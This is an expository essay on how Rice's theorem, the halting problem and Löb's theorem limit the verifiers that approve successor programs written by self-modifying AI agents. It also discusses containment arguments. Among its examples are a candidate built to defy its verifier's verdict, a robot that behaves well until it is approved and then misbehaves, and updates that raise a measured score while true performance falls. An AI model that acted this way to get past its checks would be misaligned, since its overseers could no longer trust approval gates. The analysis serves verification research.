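# The Löbian obstacle and the undecidability of program verification: two limits on approving a successor program

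## What it takes to approve a successor program

Many agents that run on large language models now write other programs and rewrite themselves. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe the usual arrangement, in which an agent proposes a change to its own code, prompts or model weights, and an automated gate (such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer) accepts or rejects it. Rice's theorem (1953), from the theory of computation, and Löb's theorem (1955), from the theory of formal proof, limit what such gates can achieve. Löb's theorem matters when the gate works by proving things about the new program.

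The *parent* is the agent that makes the decision, and the *successor* is the program it may build or become. The two can be almost identical. A parent that changes one line of its own code has a successor, and so does a parent that starts a second copy of itself. The *specification* is the condition the successor's behaviour must meet to deserve approval. Moser and colleagues use a comparative specification, in which every program is assigned a score and a successor deserves approval if it scores higher than its parent. A specification can also apply to the successor alone, such as "never deletes a file outside this folder". A *verifier* is a procedure that takes a program's text as input and returns "approve" or "reject", or in some versions "unsure".

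A verifier can err in two directions. It may approve a program that fails the specification, and a verifier that never does this is *reliable*. It may also turn away a program that meets the specification, and a verifier that approves every such program is *exhaustive*. Either virtue is easy to have alone. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly reliable, one that approves everything is perfectly exhaustive, and neither needs to read a line of code. The difficulty lies in having both. (Moser and colleagues call the two virtues "sound" and "complete", but logicians also apply those words to theories, in other senses, so the plainer words are safer here.)

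### The two registers

In a toy example, two registers (memory cells that each hold a whole number) start at 0. The goal is to set them to two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, which must be 2 and 6. Success earns $20, leaving the registers alone earns $0, and any other setting costs $1,000. The parent may build a successor to set the registers.

At these prices, one mistake cancels the earnings from fifty correct settings, while inaction costs nothing. A natural specification is therefore that the successor either sets the registers to 2 and 6, in either order, or never sets them. For simplicity, suppose that a successor sets both registers at once and does so at most once. A stricter specification would require the successor to earn the $20.

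A parent could solve the two equations itself, but the example stands in for harder tasks, where a parent builds a successor to find answers that the parent does not have. MIRI's *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls the general point the "Vingean principle". A parent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so the parent has to reason about the successor in abstract terms.

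Suppose the successor goes through pairs of numbers in some order, computes the sum and product of each pair, and sets the registers to the first pair whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. A parent that reads this code can approve the successor on general grounds, by concluding that whatever pair it sets will be correct, without working out which pair that is. The parent could instead run the successor in a simulation and look at the result, but not if the successor's work is too long for the parent to repeat.

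### What programs compute

Simulation's second weakness is that it may never end. Suppose a program takes a whole number *n* and tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, looking for a number whose square is *n*. It halts at 3 when given 9, but runs forever when given 10, because no number works and the program sets no upper limit. Such a program computes a *partial function*, a rule that gives an output for some inputs and none for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* uses this kind of unbounded search to motivate the notion. Moser and colleagues also model agents as partial functions, since an agent that can run arbitrary loops and call tools may also fail to halt.

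A *semantic property* of a program depends only on the partial function that the program computes. "Returns 0 on every input" is semantic, but "has fewer than a hundred lines" is not, because adding instructions that add 5 and then subtract it again makes a program longer without changing the function it computes. For the same reason, every computable function has infinitely many programs. The register specification is semantic if the pair that a successor sets counts as its output, since it then permits any program that outputs 2 and 6, in either order, or outputs nothing.

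A property is *decidable* if one algorithm always halts and correctly determines whether any given input has the property. Primality is decidable because an algorithm can reject 0 and 1 and, for any larger *n*, check whether a smaller number above 1 divides it evenly. The algorithm does not have to be fast.

A set is *computably enumerable* if some algorithm can list its members one by one, though it may never confirm that something is absent. The standard example is the set of all pairs of a program and an input on which that program halts. An algorithm can list this set by numbering all pairs of a program and an input, then running pair 1 for one step, pairs 1 and 2 for two steps each, pairs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on, printing each pair whose run halts. Every halting pair eventually appears. The square-searching program with input 10 never does. A person can see why, but the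 listing procedure never establishes that this pair is absent, because a pair that has not appeared after a billion steps may still halt later.

An algorithm that lists a set's members can therefore confirm that an item is in the set, but it can't always confirm that an item is outside it. If a second algorithm could list everything outside the set, running both would settle every case, because each item would eventually appear on one of the two lists. Testing a successor on a simulated copy of the registers has the same limitation. If the successor ever sets a wrong pair, the simulation will eventually reveal it. If the successor has set nothing so far, running it longer may reveal a wrong pair, or may go on forever without result.

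### Theories, proofs and a formula for "T proves φ"

If simulating the successor would take too much time or too many resources, the parent can still try to prove that it meets the specification. The announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper on agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, gives a further reason to prefer proof to statistical testing when an agent modifies itself many times. Testing leaves some chance of error at each modification, so the overall risk grows with the number of modifications. For example, if each modification carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a catastrophic fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a thousand modifications is about 63 per cent. A proof carries no comparable risk per step as long as its axioms are true.

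Nobody in this literature presents the approach as a design for a real system. The 2013 announcement describes the paper's content as very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compares it to working out how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power before anyone tries to build a chess computer. MIRI also thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but in 2015 it considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available. One reader of the announcement was unpersuaded and asked why this model should bear on real systems any more than a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions. The theorems hold either way, but how closely a real parent resembles the one in the model is open to dispute.

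A *formal theory* consists of axioms and rules of inference in an exact symbolic language, such that an algorithm can check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a rule has been used correctly. Peano arithmetic is the standard example. Its axioms govern zero, the step from one whole number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include an induction scheme, which supplies infinitely many axioms of the same form. An algorithm can still recognise these axioms by checking whether a formula has that form.

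A *proof* in a theory is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The list proves its last formula. A *proof checker* is a program that goes through a finite list of formulas line by line and reports whether every step is correct. It always halts, so the property "this list is a proof of φ" is decidable for any formula φ. The provable formulas are computably enumerable, because an algorithm can generate all finite lists of formulas, run the checker on each and print the last line of every list that passes. But a formula that has not yet appeared may still appear later, and for a theory like Peano arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it has a proof.

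Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, and the checker needs no information about where the proof came from. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin wants self-modifying programs to work this way, with each modification accompanied by its own proof.

Let T be a formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T is *consistent* if it never proves both a formula and its negation. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove a false statement as long as it does not also prove that statement's negation.

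Löb's theorem is about what T can prove concerning T's own proofs. Formulas of arithmetic are about whole numbers, and it may seem odd that one of them could express anything about proofs. Kurt Gödel's solution was to turn formulas and proofs into numbers. Give each symbol of the language a number, and a formula becomes a sequence of numbers. A sequence can then go into a single number by way of the primes. In the coding that the *Recursive Functions* entry uses, the sequence 3, 1, 4 becomes

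2⁴ × 3² × 5⁵ = 450,000,

where each exponent is one more than the corresponding entry. Factoring 450,000 and subtracting 1 from each exponent gives the sequence back. A proof is a sequence of formulas, and since each formula already has a number, the same trick packs the whole proof into one (enormous) number.

Once the coding is in place, "*x* is the number of a proof in T of the formula with number *y*" is a relation between two whole numbers, and a proof checker can decide whether it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that arithmetic has a formula for every decidable relation between numbers. The formula for this relation is usually called Prf(*x*, *y*). Replacing *y* with the number of φ and prefixing "there is an *x* such that" gives a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □φ, that is true exactly when T proves φ.

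φ and □φ are different sentences. If φ is "2 + 6 = 8", then φ is about a sum, while □φ is about the existence of a huge number with a certain pattern of prime factors. If T proves φ, it can also prove □φ, because checking that a particular list of formulas is a proof takes only ordinary calculation, which T can carry out. If φ has no proof, T may be unable to prove that it has none. Inferring φ from □φ assumes that what T proves is true, at least in the case of φ.

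### Three questions about a successor

A parent that considers a successor, or a theorist who considers the parent, may be asking any of three things:

1. Does this successor meet the specification?
2. Can one algorithm answer that question correctly for every possible successor?
3. Can the parent's theory T prove that this successor meets the specification?

The first question has a yes-or-no answer that does not depend on anyone's ability to find it. A successor that will set the registers to 3 and 5 after ten billion steps fails the specification even if nobody runs it that long. The second question is about a single method for judging an infinite collection of programs, so no fact about one successor alone can settle it. The third question is about one successor and a particular theory, and its answer can change with the theory, because a proof may be impossible in T but straightforward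 in a theory with one more axiom.

The last two kinds of failure are easily confused because logicians call both "undecidable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this confusion. A single sentence is undecidable in a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. A class of questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every one of them.

The successor that tests pairs before it sets the registers is an easy case. T can prove from the code that it meets the specification, because every path to the instruction that sets the registers passes the tests for 8 and 12. This proof may not work for other successors, whose code may not contain these tests. Another successor might search for proofs in T and set the registers to a pair only after it finds a proof that the pair is correct. The parent may understand this code just as well, but to show that any pair the successor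 sets will be correct, it has to infer "this pair is correct" from "T proves that this pair is correct", for pairs and proofs it has not seen.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle as separate obstacles to self-improvement. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty of trusting a successor that will act on proofs in the parent's own theory. The two are separate because Rice's theorem concerns the second question, whether one algorithm can judge all successors, while Löb's theorem concerns this special case of the third.

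## Rice's theorem: no algorithm can judge every successor

A verifier that could judge every successor would have to determine, among other things, which programs eventually halt. The *halting problem* is to find an algorithm that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. A short proof shows that no such algorithm exists.

Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write another program, q, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p would halt with its own text as input. If the answer is yes, q loops forever, and if it is no, q stops. When q runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that q halts, and stops if H outputs that q does not halt. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

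Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the halting problem nor this proof in that paper. Turing's machines run forever by design, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Turing did prove that no algorithm can determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

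Rice's theorem shows that the undecidability of halting matters even when a parent only needs to check what a successor does to the registers.

### The theorem

Call a semantic property *non-trivial* if at least one computable partial function has it and at least one lacks it. According to Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable: no algorithm can take an arbitrary program, always halt, and correctly report whether the function that the program computes has the property. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines "non-trivial" with an "or" where it needs an "and". Read literally, its definition would cover every property.)

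Rice's original result, published in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), was about the set of outputs that a program produces over all its inputs. Rice concluded that no general method can extract any information about that set from the program, although there will be "special methods for particular functions". The version that textbooks now give covers the whole function, including which input produces which output.

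Both conditions on the property are necessary. If a property is trivial, a verifier can return the same answer every time and always be right. If it is not semantic, a verifier may be able to decide it by reading the program's text, as it can for a limit on a program's length. Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to any non-trivial set of functions that someone might regard as safe, on the grounds that safety depends on what a system does and not on how its source code looks. The theorem covers the register specification too, since some programs set the registers to 2 and 6 and others set them to 3 and 5.

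### A proof from the halting problem

The usual proof is a *reduction*. It shows that anyone with a perfect verifier could use it to solve the halting problem.

Take the stricter register specification, under which a successor must earn the $20, and suppose that a verifier for it always halts, is reliable and is exhaustive. Let M be any program and *w* any input. Build a successor S that does two things:

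1. Run M on *w*, and ignore the result.
2. Set the registers to 2 and 6.

If M halts on *w*, S goes on to the second step and earns $20. If M runs forever, S never gets past the first step, leaves the registers at 0 and earns nothing. The verifier therefore approves S exactly when M halts on *w*. We can build S by pasting M and *w* into a template, without ever running it. Building S and giving it to the verifier would then be an algorithm for the halting problem, so the verifier cannot exist.

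The more lenient specification also permits a successor that never sets the registers. This S would meet it whether or not M halts, so we could learn nothing about M from the verdict. If the second step instead sets the registers to 3 and 5, S fails the specification if M halts and meets it if M runs forever, so we can again tell from the verdict whether M halts.

The general proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full, has the same two versions. It starts with a silent program, one that never returns output on any input. If the silent program lacks the property, we choose a program that has it. If the silent program has the property, we choose one that lacks it. S runs M on *w* and then behaves like the chosen program. S therefore computes the same function as the chosen program if M halts on *w*, and the same function as the silent program if M does not. Only one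 of those functions has the property, so a correct verdict on S reveals whether M halts on *w*.

M can be very hard to judge. For example, it could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and an exponent *n* above 2 such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. The search never ends because no counterexample exists, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. A successor that has to finish this search before setting the registers to 3 and 5 will therefore never set them, so it meets the lenient specification. A programmer could write a verifier with the right answer for this one successor built in, but nobody can write a verifier that is right about every M.

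### Programs that use their own text

A different proof constructs a successor that works against its verifier. It relies on *Kleene's recursion theorem*, which in effect lets a programmer assume that a program can fetch its own complete text and compute with it. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025), a University of Toronto computer science course handout, treats this ability as an extra instruction named GetSelf.

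Formally, for any algorithm *f* that always halts and turns one program text into another, there is a program *e* such that *e* and *f*(*e*) compute the same function. To derive GetSelf, let *f*(*e*) be a program that contains the text of *e*, pasted in by *f*, and performs some task on it. The theorem supplies an *e* that behaves like *f*(*e*), and so like a program that performs the task on its own text. Moschovakis points out in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short 1938 note.

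It may seem impossible for a program to contain its own text, since the copy would have to include a copy of the copy, and so on. An English instruction shows the way out:

Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes down the instruction itself. Hadzilacos's construction works the same way, with two parts, A and B. B takes any program text *m* and outputs the text of a longer program, which produces *m* and then runs *m* with its own text as input. A produces the text of B and passes it to B. B then outputs the text of a program that produces the text of B and runs B on it. That program is A followed by B, which is the program already running. A further part can then do anything computable with this text, such as submit it to a verifier.

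An ordinary software agent needs no such trick if it can open its own source files. Language models are a harder case. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Kleene's theorem to construct programs that simulate and modify themselves, and they prove that improvement is undecidable in general. They caution that the existence of such programs does not show that current language models have complete access to their own workings. The impossibility proof does not depend on whether they do, because it needs only one self-reading program among those the verifier must judge.

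### A successor that defies its verdict

Moser and colleagues use the recursion theorem to prove the first result of their paper on self-improvement. Their score is deliberately simple. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. The parent outputs 0, so it scores 0, and a successor deserves approval exactly when it scores 1. Suppose that a verifier always halts and is both reliable and exhaustive. Now consider a candidate that, on input 0, does the following:

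1. Obtain its own text.
2. Run the verifier on that text, as a proposed replacement for the parent.
3. Output 0 if the verifier returns "approve", and output 1 if it returns "reject".

If the verifier approves the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and scores no higher than its parent. The verifier has then approved a program that fails the specification, so it is not reliable. If the verifier rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1 and scores higher than its parent. The verifier has then rejected a program that meets the specification, so it is not exhaustive. These are the only two possible verdicts, so no verifier can be both reliable and exhaustive.

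For the registers, the same candidate sets them to 3 and 5 if the verifier approves it and to 2 and 6 if the verifier rejects it. In general, the score can be anything that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Hadzilacos proves Rice's theorem itself this way, with a machine that behaves like one without the property when the verdict is "yes" and like one with it when the verdict is "no".

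Making the verifier more sophisticated does not help, because the candidate contains whichever verifier will judge it. If the verifier simulated the candidate, the simulation would include a run of the verifier on the candidate, which would start another simulation, and so on without end, so the verifier would never return a verdict. A verifier could instead reject every program that contains a copy of the verifier, but then it would reject the candidate, which would output 1 and so should have been approved.

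Once the parent is fixed, this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. They see one advantage in having a concrete program that is good if rejected and bad if approved, which they treat as a formal counterpart of programs that exploit their evaluators. The two proofs differ less than they suggest, because the reduction also yields such a program. The supposed verifier can be used to build the halting algorithm H, and H can be used to build q. The program is then the successor that runs q on q's own text before setting the registers to 2 and 6. If the verifier approves this successor, q loops and the successor earns nothing. If the verifier rejects it, q halts and the successor earns $20. Kleene's theorem yields such a program more directly.

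### Search, coin flips and secrecy

A parent needs only one good successor, not a verdict on every program. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a *searcher*, which receives the parent and the code of a generator that produces an endless list of proposals. The searcher must always halt and return either a proposal from the list or "none found". Any proposal it returns must improve on the parent, and it must return one if the list contains an improvement. This looks much easier than judging every program, because the searcher can skip difficult proposals and read the generator's code.

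It is still impossible for some generators. One such generator first proposes a special program and then proposes only copies of the parent. The special program runs the searcher on this same generator, which Kleene's theorem makes possible. It outputs 0 if the searcher returns the special program and 1 if the searcher returns anything else. If the searcher returns the special program, that program scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the searcher returns anything else, the special program scores 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list. This worst-case result does not show that searches through ordinary proposals must fail.

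Letting the verifier flip coins does not avoid this limit. Moser and colleagues show that a randomised verifier that is right with probability at least two thirds on every program could be turned into a perfect verifier without coins. If the randomised verifier halts on every sequence of coin flips, there are only finitely many sequences to check. An ordinary program can work through them all, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve the candidate if that probability is at least one half. Its verdicts would always be correct, which the earlier proof rules out. The same argument works for any permitted error rate below one half, so no randomised verifier can guarantee a lower worst-case error rate than one that ignores the program and tosses a fair coin.

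In practice, keeping the verifier's code secret prevents a programmer or agent from writing the defiant candidate, which has to contain that code. But the candidate still exists as a possible program, so the verifier is not both reliable and exhaustive over all programs. Moser and colleagues say secrecy defends against a specific attacker but leaves the guarantee as false as before. Secrecy can also become less effective, because each approval or rejection gives an agent more data for learning to predict the verifier. Giving the verifier a memory and letting it change its standards over time does not help either, because for every state of that memory there is a candidate that defeats the verifier in that state.

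Their proofs do not apply to a verifier that consults a human, because the candidate can't run a human reviewer as a subroutine. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, partly address this case with a verifier that need not be an algorithm. It has the robot's program, tests the robot in situations it chooses, watches for a finite time, and then gives a verdict on everything the robot might ever do. Their proof uses a robot that behaves well indefinitely unless the verifier approves it. If approved, it misbehaves. The robot can follow the verifier's progress, so it can wait for the verdict instead of predicting it. The argument assumes that the verdict doesn't depend on which test the verifier chose, and that the robot learns the verdict and remains free to act on it. The last assumption is hard to avoid if the robot needs approval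 to operate. A cautious reviewer can still reject this robot, but that means losing a robot that would have behaved well after the rejection.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs of Rice's theorem assume that the specification is semantic and non-trivial. They also make six assumptions about the verifier and the programs it must judge.

1. The verifier always halts. In the reduction, a verifier that ran forever on S would give no answer about M. In the self-referential proof, the candidate cannot choose an output until the verifier returns a verdict. Without this assumption, a perfect record is possible for some specifications. For a parent that scores 0, a verifier can run the candidate and return "approve" if it outputs 1, and otherwise never return anything. This verifier approves every improvement and nothing else. Given the defiant candidate, it runs forever, and so does the candidate,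 which therefore deserves no approval.

2. The verifier answers only "approve" or "reject". An "unsure" about S would leave the halting question open, and the defiant candidate has no instruction for that case. A programmer could add one that makes the candidate output 1. The verifier would then have failed to approve a good program, so "unsure" helps only if the parent no longer insists on an exhaustive verifier.

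3. The verifier is reliable. With the $20 specification, the reduction uses this to infer from "approve" that M halts. The self-referential proof uses it only in the case where the verifier approves the candidate. A verifier that approves everything escapes both proofs.

4. The verifier is exhaustive. The reduction uses this to infer from "reject" that M runs forever, and the self-referential proof uses it only in the case where the verifier rejects the candidate. A verifier that rejects everything escapes both proofs. (In the reduction for the lenient specification, reliability and exhaustiveness swap roles, since there "approve" means that M runs forever.)

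5. The verifier must handle all programs. The reduction needs successors that can contain any M whatever, while the self-referential proof needs only one successor, which contains the verifier. These are different demands. A restricted programming language in which every program halts cannot express every M, but it may still be able to express the verifier. If the parent has only a short list of successors to consider, neither S nor the defiant candidate need be on it.

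6. Behaviour is unbounded. In the reduction, M may run for any length of time before S does anything that counts. In the self-referential proof, the candidate needs enough time to run the verifier to the end. If only the first million steps counted, a verifier could run each successor for a million steps and look at the result. Moser and colleagues point out that such a verifier takes more than a million steps itself, so a candidate that ran it as a subroutine would run out of time and score 0.

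The sixth assumption matters even for programs that always halt. Rice showed that the result about sets of outputs still holds if the verifier has to be right only about programs that halt on every input. For example, take a program that, given a number *n*, runs M on *w* for *n* steps, outputs the pair 3 and 5 if M has halted by then, and outputs 2 and 6 if it has not. This program always halts. It outputs a wrong pair for some *n* exactly when M halts on *w*, so no algorithm can determine for every such program whether all its outputs are correct. The output for any single *n* is easy to check by running the program, but there are infinitely many inputs to check.

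Robots that never stop working raise the same difficulty. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen model a robot that repeatedly reads its sensors and responds, with a fixed limit on the computation in each cycle. The robot can simulate M in the background, a few steps at a time, and change its behaviour if M ever halts. From this they prove a counterpart of Rice's theorem for properties such as always obeying the law, provided, roughly, that a later violation still counts whatever the robot did before it. The robot always responds on time, but whether it will always obey the law can still depend on whether M halts.

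## Does undecidability stop anyone verifying a particular successor?

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that judges every possible successor correctly. Some authors go further and conclude that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known version of this argument. The paper attracted a lot of press attention after the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2021.

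### The containment argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Containing a machine means stopping it whenever its program R, run on input D, would harm humans, and letting it run otherwise.
2. This requires a procedure that always halts and correctly determines, for any R and D, whether the run would harm humans.
3. No such procedure exists.
4. A superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, so no procedure can contain it.

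The proof of step 3 uses the same reduction from the halting problem as the proof for the registers, with harm in place of the $20. A program called HaltHarm takes a machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, and then does something harmful.

HaltHarm is a single program, and only its input varies. The proof therefore shows that even when the program is fixed and its code is known, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the run will be harmful.

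A parent instead decides once, before the successor runs, whether the successor meets the specification on all inputs. If the specification rules out harm, the parent can reject HaltHarm immediately, because some machines halt at once and HaltHarm does harm when given one of them. The undecidable task is to use HaltHarm anyway, with a controller that allows its harmless runs and blocks the rest.

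Step 4 is the weakest. Suppose a successor accepts any program as input, runs it in a simulation and waits for it to output a pair of numbers. If the pair has sum 8 and product 12, the successor sets the registers to those numbers. Otherwise it leaves the registers alone. This successor can run every program, yet a short proof shows that it never sets a wrong pair. No algorithm can determine for every input whether the successor will earn the $20, but that doesn't matter under the lenient specification. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any machine and that its programming language contains an instruction that harms humans, but neither assumption implies that R would ever carry out that instruction.

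A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. The successor in the register example is as expressive as a program can be, and parts of its behaviour are undecidable, but the part the parent has to verify is decidable.

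Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine whether a machine is superintelligent, and that we may therefore not notice when one arrives. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of the theorem. Fox builds a separate formalism for traits of machines, such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether such traits are decidable. One reason for caution is that Rice's theorem covers properties of the function a program computes, and the same function can be harmless on a laptop but dangerous in the controls of a crane. "Harms humans" becomes a semantic property only once someone has specified what the outputs do. This objection does not apply to the HaltHarm proof, which starts from the halting problem and does not need Rice's theorem.

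### All programs and one program

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge soon replied to the containment argument. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. If undecidability made verification impossible, nobody could verify anything about any program, yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable.

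The same disagreement has come up on internet forums. *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* uses the theorem to object to thought experiments in which one agent reads another's source code to learn how it makes decisions. It concludes that an agent cannot reliably do this even for a clone with the same code as its own. One reply gives the standard correction, that the theorem rules out an algorithm that works for all programs but does not rule out proofs about specific programs. A clone is one specific program, so Rice's theorem does not prevent an agent from proving things about it, though other obstacles may.

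Computability theory does not rule out a program that gives the correct verdict on every successor in a finite list. For ten successors there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of verdicts, one of which is correct, and a trivial program prints it. However, it is possible that nobody knows which of the 1,024 programs that is, so the parent still needs a reason to believe a particular verdict.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows how hard that can be. A *busy beaver* is a simple machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves as many marks as any halting machine with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. The record for five states, set in 1989, was a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 marks. In 2016, every attempt to prove that about 40 others never halt had still failed. Alfonseca and colleagues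 inferred that judging a superintelligence, which has far more states, must be harder still.

In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled every remaining five-state machine and confirmed that none can beat the 1989 machine's record. Its members checked the proof with Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The general problem is still undecidable, but people could prove the answers in these particular cases. Finding those proofs took 35 years, even though each machine is small enough to describe on an index card.

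### Finding a program that is useful and provable

A designer's freedom to choose a program helps only if at least one option is both useful and possible to verify. CSER notes that designers can write code so that it is easier to verify, and that they have proved an operating system is correctly implemented. The operating system is a strong example because it runs whatever programs its users start. The near-copies that the agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* approve are also a much narrower class than arbitrary code.

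Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They grant that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input, and be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express every computable function. They consider this unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

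That is an engineering forecast that no theorem supports. The programming language matters less than they suggest, because a program that only returns 0 is easy to verify in any language. Rich inputs are a more serious difficulty. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and doubts that a system that ran them indiscriminately would deserve to be called superintelligent. But it concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk. Fox likewise thinks that proofs may be possible for certain systems and properties, such as humans being able to switch the system off, but describes certainty as "a tremendously high bar".

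How hard a successor is to verify depends on the specification. A parent can often prove that a successor will do nothing wrong without being able to prove that it will do anything useful. If the successor must never set a wrong pair, it only needs to test for 8 and 12 before setting the registers, however obscure the code that searches for a pair. If the successor must also earn the $20, the parent needs a proof that the search will succeed. This is easy for two equations with small solutions. But if the successor searches for a counterexample to an open conjecture, a proof that it will find one would refute the conjecture, so the parent would have to do that before approving the successor.

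The test also has to exist. Anyone can check a pair of numbers with one addition and one multiplication, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an action will harm someone.

### Programs that always halt and machines with finite memory

A designer can restrict all successors to a class for which an algorithm settles the question, instead of looking for a proof for each one.

One option is to write successors in a language in which every valid program halts. A reply to *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* mentions Idris and Coq, though Idris guarantees halting only if the programmer turns on the relevant check. Any single run is then decidable, which is enough to verify a successor that takes no input, such as the simplest ones for the registers. It is not enough for a successor that must behave well on infinitely many inputs, because of Rice's result for programs that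 always halt.

The restriction also excludes some harmless programs. We can list all the programs in the language that take a number and return a number. Another program, given *n*, runs the *n*th program on the list with input *n* and adds 1 to the result. It always halts, because every program on the list does. But for every *n*, its output on input *n* differs from the *n*th program's, so no program on the list computes the same function. No language of this kind can express every computable function that always returns an answer.

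Another way is to model the successor as a machine with finite memory. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2*ᵐ* states. If it runs without further input for more than 2*ᵐ* steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so a verifier can stop simulating it. If the machine reads sensors, the verifier can instead check every state that some sequence of readings could lead to.

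Every real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but searching all its states can be infeasible. Twenty bits give about a million states, which a laptop can search in moments. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) regard a search of 2⁸⁰ states as tractable, and contrast it with a search of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a machine with one megabit of memory. At a billion states per second, even 2⁸⁰ states would take one computer about 38 million years, or a billion computers two weeks. No conceivable computer could search the larger space. Melo and colleagues also note that checking a computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it.

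### Time limits and a score that rises while performance falls

Test suites usually have a third restriction, a time limit. Moser and colleagues prove that, with limits, a searcher can do what their earlier theorems rule out. Their program still scores 1 for halting and outputting 1, but now has to do so within T steps. The searcher looks at the first B proposals, allows a fixed number of steps to generate each one and T steps to run it, and returns the first that scores higher than the parent. With B at 100 and both step limits at a million, this takes at most a little over 200 million simulated steps. The searcher always halts, and any proposal it returns improves the measured score. If all B proposals are generated within the step limit and at least one improves the score, the searcher finds one.

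The limits can vary with the parent and the generator, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance. For agents that interact with an environment, Moser and colleagues need further assumptions, including finitely many actions and observations, probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions, and a cap on computation at each step. Without these assumptions, even comparing two scores exactly can be undecidable.

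The flaw is that this guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time and the true score falls every time. A benchmark has 2*k* tasks. The true score counts the tasks that a program eventually solves, and the measured score counts those it solves within T steps. The original program solves all 2*k* tasks, but it idles for T + 1 steps on each before answering, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program answer one more task immediately and give a wrong answer on another that it used to solve slowly. With *k* = 3 there are six tasks:

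| Program | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that always judges the measured score correctly accepts all three updates. In general, *k* updates raise the measured score from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. No program in the series refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Each one is faster on one more task, and the gate misses the lost answers because they would have arrived after the time limit.

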